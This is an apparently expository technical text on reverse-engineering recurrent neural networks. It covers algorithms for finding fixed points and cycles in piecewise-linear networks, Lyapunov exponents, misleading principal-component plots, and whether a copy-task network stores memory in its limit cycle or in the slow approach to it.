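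On the one-unit network, a search for fixed points that starts in the negative region finds z* = 2, moves to the positive region because 2 is positive, and finds 0.4. A search for 3-cycles that starts from 1, 1, 0 finds −6, 10, −14. Their signs are 0, 1, 0, and solving for that order gives 6/11, 14/11, −10/11, whose signs are 1, 1, 0 again. The search alternates between these two virtual cycles until it runs out of attempts. This network has no 3-cycle, but in a large network, a search that missed an existing one would look the same.

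In tests on two-unit networks, the number of orders that SCYFI tried before it found a cycle grew roughly in proportion to k, rather than exponentially as in an exhaustive search. Eisenmann and colleagues then built larger networks around a known fixed point. The number of regions tried depended on the eigenvalues, but in the cases they considered reasonable it grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly. They also trained a network with 2²⁰ regions on the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron, and SCYFI found a stable 39-cycle in it that corresponds to the neuron's spiking.

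The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than these results. With enough random restarts, SCYFI will start in every region, but a 99 per cent chance of starting in one particular region takes about 4.6 times as many restarts as there are regions. Fast convergence has also been proved for two families of networks, both with weights so small that every step brings any two states closer together. Such a network has one fixed point and no cycles, and simply running it would also lead to the fixed point.

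There is also evidence that SCYFI misses fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) considers networks whose weight matrix has low rank, which confines the activity driving the ReLUs to a few dimensions. The ReLU borders divide this low-dimensional space into far fewer than 2^P regions. With 100 ReLUs and two dimensions there are at most 5,051, few enough to solve one by one. On a network with 17 fixed points, this exhaustive method found all of them, while SCYFI, given the same number of matrix inversions, generally did not. SCYFI could be faster on other networks, according to the paper, but in some cases it failed to converge in the time allowed.

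### Minimizing speed in smooth networks

A network with tanh units has no regions to list. Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013 to look for its fixed points by minimizing a measure of speed,

q(z) = ‖F(z) − z‖²

where F is one step of the network without input. The weights stay as they are, and the optimizer moves z until q is as small as it can get nearby. At a fixed point q is zero, and at a slow point it has a small positive value.

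The results depend on the starting states and the threshold. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) takes its starting states from the trained network's activity, so that the search stays in the part of the space the network uses. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 recorded states and keeps slow points as well as fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a study of networks that produce two brain rhythms, uses six starting states per rhythm and accepts only points with q below 10⁻¹⁰.

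The analyst then approximates the network near each fixed point with a linear system and computes its eigenvalues. As *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains, this step is justified by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue has a modulus of exactly 1, the value an ideal linear memory needs. It also doesn't specify how far from the fixed point the approximation holds. In a piecewise-linear network, the linear equation is exact up to the border of the region.

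Unlike SCYFI, speed minimization can find slow points when there is no fixed point. In the slow one-unit network from the first section, both fixed points were virtual, so SCYFI would alternate between them and return nothing. Minimizing q would lead to z = 0, where the state moves by only 0.001 per step and q is 10⁻⁶. The analyst would record a slow point there with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ but discard it with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰.

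For cycles, the advantage is reversed. In the network with the 2-cycle, q is zero only at 0.4, where the state almost never stays. On the cycle, the state moves by 8/7 at every step, so q is well above zero there. Minimizing the speed over two steps together could find the cycle, but this requires knowing or guessing the period. If minimizing q finds only unstable fixed points in a trained network, the network may still be storing something in a cycle.

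### Boundaries between basins

Finding the fixed points and cycles doesn't determine which starting states lead to which attractor. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin, and the border between two basins usually runs through a saddle, which is a fixed point or cycle that attracts along some directions and repels along others. The states that converge to the saddle form its stable manifold, which lies on the border because small pushes to opposite sides lead to different attractors. The unstable manifold consists of the states that converge to the saddle when time runs backward.

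Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) presented an algorithm that traces both manifolds in ReLU networks. In the region that contains the saddle, the stable manifold is a flat piece spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have a modulus below 1. The algorithm samples points on this piece and runs the network backward to find which neighbouring regions they come from. It fits a flat or curved piece to the points that arrive in each new region, then repeats the process from there.

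Running the network backward only works if each state has exactly one predecessor. The one-unit network with the 2-cycle can't be run backward from 0.7, because both −0.6 and 0.2 lead there, and no later readout can distinguish the two. To prevent this, Eisenmann and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the determinants of the regions' matrices positive. Applying it to about 1 per cent of the regions, chosen from those that the trajectories visit, made the networks almost fully invertible.

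In a first check on two-dimensional maps, the method gave the same basins as brute-force simulation from a grid of starting states. For a network trained on the Duffing oscillator, a standard system with two stable resting points, the computed boundary agreed with the trajectories of the true system. For a network trained on the chaotic Lorenz system, the manifolds were close to those computed from the original equations. Each result was scored by whether states on the computed manifold approach the saddle while other states stay away, with 1 being best. The Duffing network scored 0.97 and the Lorenz network 0.78.

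Two other tests are closer to memory. An AL-RNN with 15 units, six of them PWL, learned a decision task with two choices and formed a stable fixed point for each. These points were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so overturning either choice takes a disturbance of about the same size. Another AL-RNN, with 25 units, six of them PWL, learned the voltage of a cortical neuron. It had a stable 38-cycle for spiking and a stable fixed point for rest. The cycle's lowest point was 2.3 from the boundary and the resting state was 1.2 from it, so a smaller push is enough to move the network out of rest. The score on this network was 0.76.

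If the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle cross at a point other than the saddle itself, the network has chaotic dynamics, so the algorithm can detect chaos by finding such a crossing. Eisenmann and colleagues used a similar crossing between the manifolds of two saddles to identify chaos in a network trained on human electrocardiograms. But chaotic manifolds can fold into fractals, which the algorithm's flat and curved pieces cannot represent. The number of regions to visit may grow as 2^P in the worst case, and the algorithm cannot trace the manifold of a saddle that SCYFI has missed.

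### Cycles in continuous time

*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* replaces the step-by-step update with a differential equation, in which A z + W Φ∗(z) + h is the rate of change of the state. Fixed points are the states where this rate is zero, and SCYFI needs only a change of formula to search for them.

Cycles require a different calculation because the state can cross borders at any time. Suppose a cycle starts on a border and passes through r regions. The unknowns are the M − 1 coordinates of its starting point on the border and the time it spends in each region. Requiring the state to reach each border at the right time and return to its starting point gives the same number of equations. A numerical solver needs a guess of the order of regions and rough values for the unknowns. It can find both stable and unstable cycles, and took less than 15 seconds for networks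 with fewer than 40 units and fewer than 30 PWL units.

The first test was a simulated neuron that fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. A network with 25 units, two of them PWL, learned a limit cycle, and its switches between regions coincided with the spikes. A network with six PWL units, trained on recordings from a real cortical neuron, had a limit cycle and a stable fixed point, as did the discrete-time AL-RNN. In both models, this neuron can either fire or rest. A third network was trained only on trajectories on the Lorenz attractor, which never reach the system's fixed points, but its own fixed points were close to the true ones.

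The continuous-time network helped most with irregular data. With regular samples of the simulated neuron, it reproduced the shape of the attractor about as well as the discrete network, with an error of 3.5 compared with 3.3. With only a random 10 per cent of the samples, the error rose to 6.6 for the continuous network and 15.3 for the discrete one. The continuous network also forecast irregularly sampled heartbeat recordings better.

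A limit cycle in continuous time can have any period. If a discrete-time network reproduces a cycle whose period is an irrational number of steps, its orbit is quasi-periodic and contains no k-cycle, so SCYFI cannot find it at any k.

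## What do Lyapunov exponents and principal components show, and how can they mislead?

An analyst who wants to solve for a cycle needs to know the order in which it visits the linear regions. Computing Lyapunov exponents requires only a run of the network and its Jacobians, and computing principal components requires only the recorded states. Neuroscientists can therefore compute principal components for brains whose equations are unknown. Neither method identifies a particular fixed point or cycle, so the analyst has to infer the mechanism from a few numbers or a picture, and several mechanisms can produce the same numbers or picture.

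### Exponents from products of Jacobians

In a piecewise-linear network, the Jacobian at step t is the matrix of the current region, Jₜ = A + W Dₜ. If two states differ by a small vector δ, one step later they differ by J₁δ, and after T steps by Jₜ…J₁δ with t = T. The maximum Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the fastest-growing difference changes:

λ_max = lim (1/T) ln ‖J_T J_{T−1} … J₁‖ as T → ∞

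The double bars stand for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. With an exponent of −0.1, small differences shrink by about 10 per cent per step. With a positive exponent they grow, and if the state also stays bounded, the motion is chaotic.

For a network with one unit, the Jacobian is the slope of the current rule. The 2-cycle in the preceding section alternates between slopes of −1.5 and 0.5, so a deviation shrinks to three-quarters of its size every two steps. The Lyapunov exponent is half of ln 0.75, or −0.144 per step, and 5.6 per cent of a deviation remains after 20 steps. Changing the ReLU weight from −2 to −3 makes the slope on the positive side −2.5 and the motion chaotic. At least half of the steps then fall on the positive side, so the exponent is at least half of ln(2.5 × 0.5), or 0.11, and a tiny difference grows at least ninefold in 20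 steps.

With more units, the order of the matrices matters, and the eigenvalues of the separate regions can be a poor guide. Take two PWL units with self-connections of 0.5 in A, a weight of 2 from each unit to the other, and a bias of −2.5 on both. This network has a 2-cycle between (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The two regions it visits have the matrices

J₁₀ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5] and J₀₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]

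with a semicolon between rows. The only eigenvalue of either matrix is 0.5, so in either region alone every deviation would eventually die out. But the product over one lap, J₀₁J₁₀, has eigenvalues of 4.49 and 0.014. The cycle repels, and its maximum exponent is half of ln 4.49, or 0.75.

A network of M units has M exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. The product of Jacobians turns a tiny ball of states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the long-run growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. In the two-unit example, the second exponent is half of ln 0.014, or −2.14. The two exponents add up to −1.39, or ln 0.25, because each step shrinks the area of a small patch of states to a quarter even as it stretches the patch in one direction.

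### Computing the spectrum

Multiplying thousands of Jacobians directly fails on a computer. The entries become too large or too small to represent, and every column of the product turns toward the fastest-growing direction, which hides the other exponents. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, describe the standard remedy:

1. Run the network until its state has settled, and discard these steps.
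2. Take a matrix Q whose columns are M perpendicular vectors of length 1.
3. At each further step, multiply Q by the current Jacobian.
4. Split the result by QR decomposition into a new matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which becomes the next Q, and a triangular matrix R.
5. Take the logarithm of the absolute value of each diagonal entry of R, and average these logarithms over the steps.

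Each diagonal entry is the factor by which one direction stretches or shrinks, after the decomposition removes its overlap with the directions before it. If we start the two-unit example at (3, −1) with the identity matrix as Q, the first step gives diagonal entries of 2.06 and 0.12, and the second gives 2.12 and 0.12. The averages of their natural logarithms approach 0.75 and −2.14.

The decomposition is the slowest part, so Vogt and colleagues suggest doing it only every few steps. Brenner and Koppe follow this method, running a trained network for 5,000 steps from a random state and discarding the first 500. That is plenty if deviations decay quickly, but with an exponent of −0.001, 61 per cent of a deviation remains after 500 steps, and the average would include some of the transient.

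A simulation from a random state also moves away from any repelling cycle, so the algorithm measures only the attractor that the run reaches. In a network with several attractors, the exponents can differ between basins. One run of the cortical-neuron network described earlier, which can either fire or rest, would give the exponents for only one of those two behaviors.

### What a zero exponent means

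*Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) links zero exponents to limit cycles or quasi-periodic orbits, whereas *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats a negative maximum exponent as a sign of a stable fixed point or limit cycle, and a value near zero as the border of chaos. They differ on limit cycles because the maximum exponent of a stable limit cycle is zero in continuous time but negative in discrete time.

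In continuous time, a stable limit cycle always has one Lyapunov exponent of zero. If we push the state slightly forward along the cycle, it stays ahead by the same amount of time. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) gives a short proof. Let φ(t) be the state on the cycle and f the function that gives its velocity, so that dφ/dt = f(φ). Differentiating this equation with respect to time shows that the velocity obeys the same linear equation as a small deviation from the cycle. The velocity repeats on every lap, so a deviation that starts parallel to it also repeats, and neither grows nor dies out. Deviations in the other directions shrink because the cycle attracts nearby states.

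A stable k-cycle in a discrete-time network has no neutral direction. Its k points are separate, so a state slightly ahead of one of them is off the cycle, and the network pulls it back to the same point, not to a later one. The cycle's exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalue moduli of the lap product Jₖ…J₁, divided by k, and all are negative. Monfared and Durstewitz's 3-cycle, with a multiplier of −0.64, has an exponent of −0.149.

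A discrete-time network can have a maximum exponent of zero for two reasons. The first is a quasi-periodic orbit, which gradually fills in a ring. A nudge along that ring persists, as it does in continuous time. The second is a marginal case, in which the weights happen to balance growth and decay exactly. Examples are the ring of eight cells, whose exponents are all zero, and a line of fixed points. A cycle is also marginal at the point where it loses stability. Monfared and Durstewitz's 3-cycle reaches this point at a slope of −6.25, where its multiplier is −1.

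Numerical estimates are never exactly zero, so they don't clearly separate these cases. A k-cycle that attracts weakly along its path can have an exponent of −0.001, which leaves 82 per cent of a deviation after 200 steps. Such a cycle is easy to confuse with a quasi-periodic orbit, especially in a network trained to imitate a continuous oscillation. The length of the run also limits precision. If the estimated total stretch is wrong by a factor of two, the exponent is off by 0.007 over 100 steps and by 0.00015 over 4,500.

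In a piecewise-linear network, an analyst can check whether an orbit is a stable cycle by solving for the cycle directly. If the orbit closes after k steps and every eigenvalue of the product of its Jacobians over one lap has a modulus below 1, it is a stable k-cycle, even if it attracts nearby trajectories slowly. This check matters for Brenner and Koppe's network because they report a 100-cycle with a maximum Lyapunov exponent close to zero.

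### Networks with input, and networks with a deadline

Vogt and colleagues note that most earlier uses of Lyapunov exponents in machine learning concerned autonomous dynamics, although engineers mostly use recurrent networks to process inputs. In an AL-RNN, the input term C sₜ does not appear in the Jacobian, so it can change the exponents only by moving the state into a different region. In a purely linear network, it has no effect on them.

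Crossing a border can change the sign of the exponent. The one-unit network with a ReLU weight of −3 is chaotic when it runs alone. With an input of −2 at every step, its state settles at −2, where the slope is 0.5 and the exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, 2020) found that fluctuating input can drastically reduce the dimension of a chaotic attractor and the entropy rate, which measures how quickly the chaos amplifies small uncertainties.

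For a driven network, Vogt and colleagues feed in real input sequences and average the exponents over them. In one test, a network with LSTM units predicted the next character of *War and Peace*. They used ten sequences of 100 steps, and the estimates had almost stopped changing by the last step. The calculation took about 4 per cent of the training time. If the statistics of the inputs stay the same over time, the theory guarantees the same stability for every input sequence. If the maximum exponent is negative, two copies of the network that start in slightly different states and receive the same inputs end up in the same state. Copies that start further apart may not, if the network has more than one attractor.

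Input statistics change during a copy-task trial. The autonomous exponents describe the delay, but they can mislead even there because they are limits over infinite time, and the network must produce its output after 200 steps. In the chain of eight cells, for example, the long-run exponents are all minus infinity because nothing survives eight steps. Over seven steps, however, a symbol in the first cell keeps its full size, so the finite-time exponent, ln ‖J₇…J₁‖ / 7, is zero.

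The error can also go the other way. In the slow one-unit network from the first section, the state takes about 140 steps to move from −0.1 to 0.1. A small deviation halves on the negative side, where the slope is 0.99, then doubles on the positive side, where the slope is 1.01. The exponent over the crossing is therefore about zero, as it would be for a perfect memory. Afterwards the state grows without bound and the exponent approaches ln 1.01, or about 0.01. The exponent is then positive, but the network is not chaotic because its state does not stay bounded.

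For a task with a fixed delay, it is therefore more useful to multiply the Jacobians of the delay steps alone, starting from states the network reaches after reading a sequence, and see how much the product stretches or shrinks each direction. Even this product only describes how small differences between states grow or shrink. Park and colleagues give the example of a network with two stable fixed points. All its exponents are negative, but it can store one bit indefinitely, because the bit determines which fixed point the state settles to, and the two points are far apart.

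### Principal components and the shape of activity

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of recorded states, with one row per time step and one column per unit. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction that captures the most variance, and each later one as the direction perpendicular to the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. To find these directions, the analyst subtracts each unit's mean, computes the covariance between every pair of units, and takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

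A state's score on a component is a weighted sum of the unit activities, with the component's entries as weights. To draw a trajectory, the analyst plots the scores on the first two or three components at each time step and connects the points in order. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a primer on drawing trajectories from human brain recordings, write that trajectories are comparable only if they all use the same components. For the copy task, this means fitting the components once to all sequences together, since separate fits would give each sequence its own axes.

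Dividing each component's variance by the total gives the variance spectrum, which analysts often use to judge how many dimensions the activity fills. Hadid and colleagues note that five to seven components often account for 80 to 90 per cent of the variance, even in very large datasets. Brenner and Koppe found that one component accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. That component lined up almost perfectly with the eigenvector of the network's one slow mode, which keeps a running total of the sentiment. In their copy-task network, the variance was spread over many components.

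Variance spread over many principal components does not show that the motion is complicated. If a single 1 travels round the ring of eight cells, the network follows an 8-cycle, which is a very simple orbit. But each state points along a different axis, so after subtracting the mean, seven components each hold about 14 per cent of the variance. PCA counts the flat dimensions needed to contain the path, even though the path is a single loop. The Lyapunov spectrum gives another kind of dimension, based on how many directions the motion spreads along locally. Engelken found that in chaotic networks this dimension is much smaller than the number of units.

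PCA also ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling the time steps leaves the components unchanged. The ring and the chain have the same components over the first eight steps, because a 1 that enters the first cell visits the same eight states in both. The two networks first differ on the ninth step, when the 1 returns to the first cell of the ring but vanishes from the chain. A projection can also make two trajectories appear to cross or merge when they are far apart along a component that the plot leaves out.

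### Memories in low-variance directions

Hadid and colleagues warn that the components with the most variance may not be the ones that matter for the task. Suppose one unit swings between −10 and 10 in a sine wave that is the same on every trial, while a second unit stays at 0.1 or −0.1 depending on which of two symbols the network saw. The first unit has a variance of 50 and the second 0.01. The second component therefore accounts for only 0.02 per cent of the variance, but it carries all the information about the symbol. A plot of the first component would show the same oscillation for both symbols, while a linear readout with a large weight on the second unit would recover the symbol every time.

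The variances also depend on the units' scales, which in a network are partly arbitrary. We can multiply the memory unit's activity by 1,000 without changing the network's answers if we multiply its bias and incoming weights by 1,000, divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, and leave its self-connection alone. The memory unit then has 99.5 per cent of the variance. The Lyapunov exponents do not change, because rescaling a unit does not alter the long-run growth rate of a deviation.

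A better test of a component's importance is to remove it and see whether the network can still do the task. The analyst projects the state at the cue onto the first few components, passes the result to the trained readout and counts the correct symbols. In the two-unit example, accuracy with the first component alone would fall to chance. Subtracting the average trajectory across trials before fitting the components also helps, because it removes the movement all sequences share and leaves their differences.

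### Oscillations that are not in the data

PCA can also produce oscillations from data that contain none. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that this happens with signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. Discussing this result, Dyer and Kording observe that nearly everything changes gradually, so PCA, which maximizes variance, will tend to extract wave-like components from many kinds of data.

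An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* contains a simple derivation. Suppose every neuron carries the same single bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has its own amplitude aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The shifts add a second component shaped like the bump's slope z′, which rises above zero and then dips below it. The next term adds a third component shaped like the curvature z″, which has three swings. The researchers suspected this had happened in their own analysis of a working-memory task, which pooled neurons from different recording sessions. Two of the components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

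Analysts record all units of an artificial network at the same moment, so misaligned sessions are not a problem. But a delay line still gives each unit a shifted copy of the same signal. If a smooth bump passes once through a long chain of units, the principal components will look like waves of increasing frequency, even though the activity never returns to where it started.

Random drift has a similar effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a walk with independent random steps. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between two positions depends only on how many steps they share. As a result, the score on component k follows cos(πkt/n) over a walk of n steps, and the component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This is 61 per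 cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second, however many dimensions the walk has. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves.

Such components form Lissajous curves when plotted against each other, as two sine waves of different frequencies do. The first two give a smooth arc with a turning point, and the second and third give a loop that crosses itself. Someone expecting a rotating memory could easily mistake the loop for one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein extended the analysis to a walk with a weak pull toward the origin, which updates like a leaky linear unit receiving noise. It behaves like a free walk until the pull balances the noise, which takes roughly 50 steps when the self-connection is 0.99. The result does not carry over directly to a 50-unit network during a 200-step delay, because the network has no noise and fewer dimensions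 than steps, but it is a reason not to rely on the plots alone.

The components' frequencies can help distinguish phantom oscillations from real rotation. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, phantom oscillations typically give each component its own frequency, with more variance at lower frequencies. For a random walk, the first two components have frequencies in a ratio of one to two and variances in a ratio of four to one. A real rotation in a plane at a constant radius gives two components with the same frequency and equal variance, a quarter of a cycle apart. A real rotation along a strongly stretched ellipse can also have unequal variances, so a shared frequency is the more reliable sign of rotation.

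Another check is to fit the components on the first half of a run and project the second half onto them. In *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), which applied PCA to influenza evolution, this largely removed the false concentration of a random walk's variance in one component. A network on a true cycle passes the test if each half covers at least one full lap, because the second lap lies in the same directions as the first. Holding out random time steps is a much weaker test, because in a smooth run each held-out step lies close to steps used in the fit.

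Methods that search for rotation directly can also mislead. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotational dynamics, has found rotations that did not exist. A pattern found by these methods is better supported when an independent measurement also shows it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how transformers change during training. It treats a trend in these plots as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar data show it as well.

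For a trained recurrent network, the analyst can use the equations to check independently whether a rotation in the first two principal components is real. The rotation should match the angle of a complex pair of eigenvalues in the region where the state stays during the delay. If a component shows one wave every 40 steps, for example, the angle should be near 9 degrees per step. The analyst can also keep running the network without input for several more periods. A cycle will repeat, but a wave that PCA produced from a single passing bump will not.

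## Is the memory in the cycle or in the slow approach to it?

The network with a single ReLU recalled every test sequence after 200 blank steps and settled into a 100-step cycle when Brenner and Koppe ran it without input. They explain that each sequence determines where the state enters the cycle's transient, and that the network keeps this phase information until the cue. But their summary of the task attributes the stable storage to the limit cycle. Once the state is on the cycle, only its position there can distinguish one sequence from another, while during the approach its distance and direction from the cycle can also carry information. Brenner and Koppe do not calculate how much information the cycle and the approach could each hold, but their published numbers allow rough estimates.

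### What 100 points can store

If a 100-cycle attracts every trajectory, and every trajectory has reached it by the cue, then the state at the cue is one of 100 points and carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Telling 65,536 sequences apart takes 16 bits. The recall phase cannot add the missing information, because the cue is the same on every trial.

The test results already exceed this limit. There are 65,536 possible sequences, so the 200 random test sequences were almost certainly nearly all different. The network got all of them right, so it must have been in about 200 different states at the cue. With only 100 states, it could have got at most about 76 per cent of symbols right, according to the rate–distortion bound from information theory, which limits how well a fixed number of messages can reproduce random data. Perfect recall of 200 random sequences also implies, with 95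 per cent confidence, that the network fails on fewer than 1.5 per cent of all sequences, so its memory must hold close to the full 16 bits.

Other attractors could in principle supply the missing points, but the network would need 656 separate 100-cycles to give every sequence its own point. Brenner and Koppe computed the Lyapunov exponent from one random starting state, which cannot rule out other attractors, though hundreds of them seem unlikely in a network with two linear regions. If the 100-cycle is the only attractor, more than nine of the 16 bits must be held in differences between states that have not yet disappeared as the network approaches the cycle.

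### Where the state spends the delay

The activity of the ReLU unit supports the same conclusion. Brenner and Koppe found that during the delay the network moves into the region where the ReLU is off, then returns to the other region to produce the answer. The settled 100-cycle alternates between the two regions, so a state that stays in one of them for 200 steps, or two full periods, is not on that cycle.

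While the ReLU stays off, the same matrix J acts at every step, so a difference δ between two sequences' states becomes J²⁰⁰δ by the time the cue arrives. Brenner and Koppe report a dominant eigenvalue of about 1.005 in the region that drives the transient and about 0.992 in the other. Over the delay, a difference along the dominant direction grows by a factor of 1.005²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 in the first region, and would shrink to 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20 of its original size in the second. Without noise, a linear readout can use either difference.

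However, one surviving direction is not enough to hold every sequence. At each of the eight answer steps, the readout computes a score for each of the four symbols and picks the highest. The states where two symbols tie form a flat surface, and four symbols make six pairs, so the eight steps give 48 surfaces. If the network stays in one linear region while it answers, these surfaces are also flat in the space of states at the cue. 48 lines divide a plane into at most 1,177 pieces, and 48 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 18,473. Getting 65,536 pieces, one for each sequence, takes at least four dimensions.

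The states at the cue must therefore differ along at least four directions. A dominant eigenvalue describes only one direction, or a plane if it is complex, so several other modes must also survive the delay. This is plausible because Brenner and Koppe's training penalty pulls the self-connections of half the units toward 1. All the eigenvalues for the region where the ReLU is off would show whether it is true. If it is, the network stores the sequence much as a purely linear network does, and the state would end up in the 100-cycle if the cue never came.

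### How growth and decay could balance

On the settled cycle, the state alternates between a region that expands differences and one that contracts them. Brenner and Koppe attribute the cycle's stability to this interplay, and we can estimate how the state would have to divide its time. If a fraction f of the steps falls in the contracting region, growth and decay cancel when

f ln 0.992 + (1 − f) ln 1.005 = 0

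which gives f = 0.38. In a lap of 100 steps, the state would spend about 38 steps in the contracting region and 62 in the expanding one. Rounding in the published eigenvalues alone allows anything from 34 to 42 per cent.

The estimate assumes that the direction that grows in one region is the same one that shrinks in the other. But the two regions' matrices need not share eigenvectors, and if they don't, the order in which they act matters. In the two-unit example from the discussion of Lyapunov exponents, both regions had eigenvalues of 0.5, yet the cycle that alternated between them repelled nearby trajectories. With one ReLU, the two matrices differ in only one column, but that can be enough to change the directions of the eigenvectors. An exact answer requires multiplying the 100 Jacobians in one lap.

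The estimate still helps in judging how fast the cycle could attract trajectories. If the eigenvectors did coincide, the exponent would lie between ln 0.992 and ln 1.005, or −0.008 and +0.005, however the state divided its time. If the state spent half of each lap in each region, the exponent would be −0.0015, and a difference would take about 460 steps to halve and about 3,000 to fall to 1 per cent. Such a cycle would eventually attract all trajectories, but a 200-step delay would end long before they reached it.

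### An exact cycle or an orbit that nearly closes

Brenner and Koppe report a period of exactly 100 steps and a maximum Lyapunov exponent close to zero. An attracting cycle in a discrete-time network has only negative exponents, so a value near zero could mean either a weakly attracting cycle or a quasi-periodic orbit that almost closes after 100 steps.

For a delay of 200 steps, differences in the exponent of about 1/200, or 0.005, matter. An exponent of −0.002 leaves 67 per cent of a difference after the delay, while −0.02 leaves only 2 per cent. Both values would look like zero on a plot with an axis from −1 to 1, but the transient could hold most of the memory at −0.002 and, without a very precise readout, almost none at −0.02. Brenner and Koppe averaged over 4,500 steps, enough to separate the two values, so reporting the exponent to three decimal places would help.

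The counting argument changes for a quasi-periodic orbit, because the state's phase can take any value, not just one of 100, so 6.6 bits is no longer the limit. The readout still limits the number of different answers. If the orbit filled in a circle in a single plane, each of the 48 boundaries could cross the circle at most twice, allowing at most 96 answers. The orbit would have to wind through at least four dimensions to give every sequence its own answer. Brenner and Koppe found that the activity's variance was spread over many principal components, which leaves this possibility open.

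A network could store more by keeping several independent phases. Park and colleagues consider networks in which separate groups of units each have their own limit cycle. The combined state moves on a torus, the higher-dimensional version of a ring, and the network keeps one phase per cycle indefinitely. A network with n units can keep at most n/2 such phases. In a piecewise-linear network, however, each independent limit cycle has to cross its own border, so a network with one ReLU can have only one such cycle.

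A direct test is to run the network for thousands of steps, then subtract the state at step t from the state at step t + 100. On an attracting 100-cycle, the difference shrinks until only rounding error remains, but on a quasi-periodic orbit it levels off above zero. If the true period were 100.02 steps, the state after 100 steps would be only a fiftieth of a step short of a full cycle, a gap too small to see in a plot.

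### A memory in the amplitude of a transient

*Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Ichikawa and Kaneko, 2021) gives an example of a memory that disappears once the network reaches the cycle. Ichikawa and Kaneko trained networks of 256 tanh units to decide which of two noisy sine waves had the higher frequency. The first wave lasted 13 to 17 steps, and the second followed after a silent delay of 25 to 35 steps. In testing, the first wave lasted 15 steps and the delay 30, so the delay ended at step 45. When the frequencies, which ranged from 1 to 5, differed by more than 1, the networks chose correctly over 95 per cent of the time.

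To see where the activity was heading, Ichikawa and Kaneko left out the second wave and let the network keep running. The state ended up on the same limit cycle whatever the frequency of the first wave. It approached the cycle in oscillations of slowly increasing amplitude, and the amplitude at the end of the delay encoded the frequency, with larger amplitudes for lower frequencies. This relation emerged during the delay, as states evoked by waves with the same frequency but different phases moved onto orbits with the same amplitude. When the second wave was presented, it pushed the state in one of two directions, depending on the amplitude.

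A trajectory counted as settled once the distance between its state and its state one period later first fell below 0.05. Averaged over 100 trajectories with different frequencies, settling took roughly 540 steps, about a dozen times the 45 steps from the start of the trial to the end of the delay. Once the state settled, the network had lost the frequency. The settling time also grew during training as accuracy improved. This agrees with the idea that a slower approach makes a better memory, but the published curves come from three stages of training, and many other things change as a network trains. A stronger test would compare networks that have different settling times but the same amount of training.

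Ichikawa and Kaneko also searched for slow points and found several that attracted the state along all directions except one. Activity slowed as it passed them, which helped to prolong the transient. The only true fixed points lay at the center of the limit cycle. The same amplitude code appeared with delays of 75 to 105 steps and in tasks that compared the slopes of two ramps or the noise levels of two signals. It also appeared in networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and in networks with only about 20 per cent of the possible connections.

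The copy task requires storing 16 bits, while telling apart frequencies that differ by 1 on a range from 1 to 5 takes about five levels, or 2.3 bits. A single amplitude would need 65,536 distinguishable values to store 16 bits, so a transient memory for sequences would probably use several amplitudes and phases at once. Phase is also more useful in the copy task, because Brenner and Koppe's fixed delay lets a readout use phase and amplitude together. Ichikawa and Kaneko varied the delay during training, which made the phase at the end of the delay unreliable. They note that networks trained on a small set of possible frequencies stored them as separate fixed points. The copy task's set of items is finite too, but it is far larger than the two fixed points available to a network with one ReLU.

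In a larger study, *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained networks of 1,000 units to store one stimulus across a delay and combine it with a second. When they ran the networks on without input from the end of the delay, the state always approached a stable limit cycle in 182 networks. They then lengthened the delay to as much as five times its training length. Networks that stored stimuli at separate fixed points were unaffected, but the limit-cycle networks gradually forgot, as did networks whose activity decayed toward a single fixed point. Since a stable limit cycle persists forever, the forgetting suggests that the cycle itself held little of the memory.

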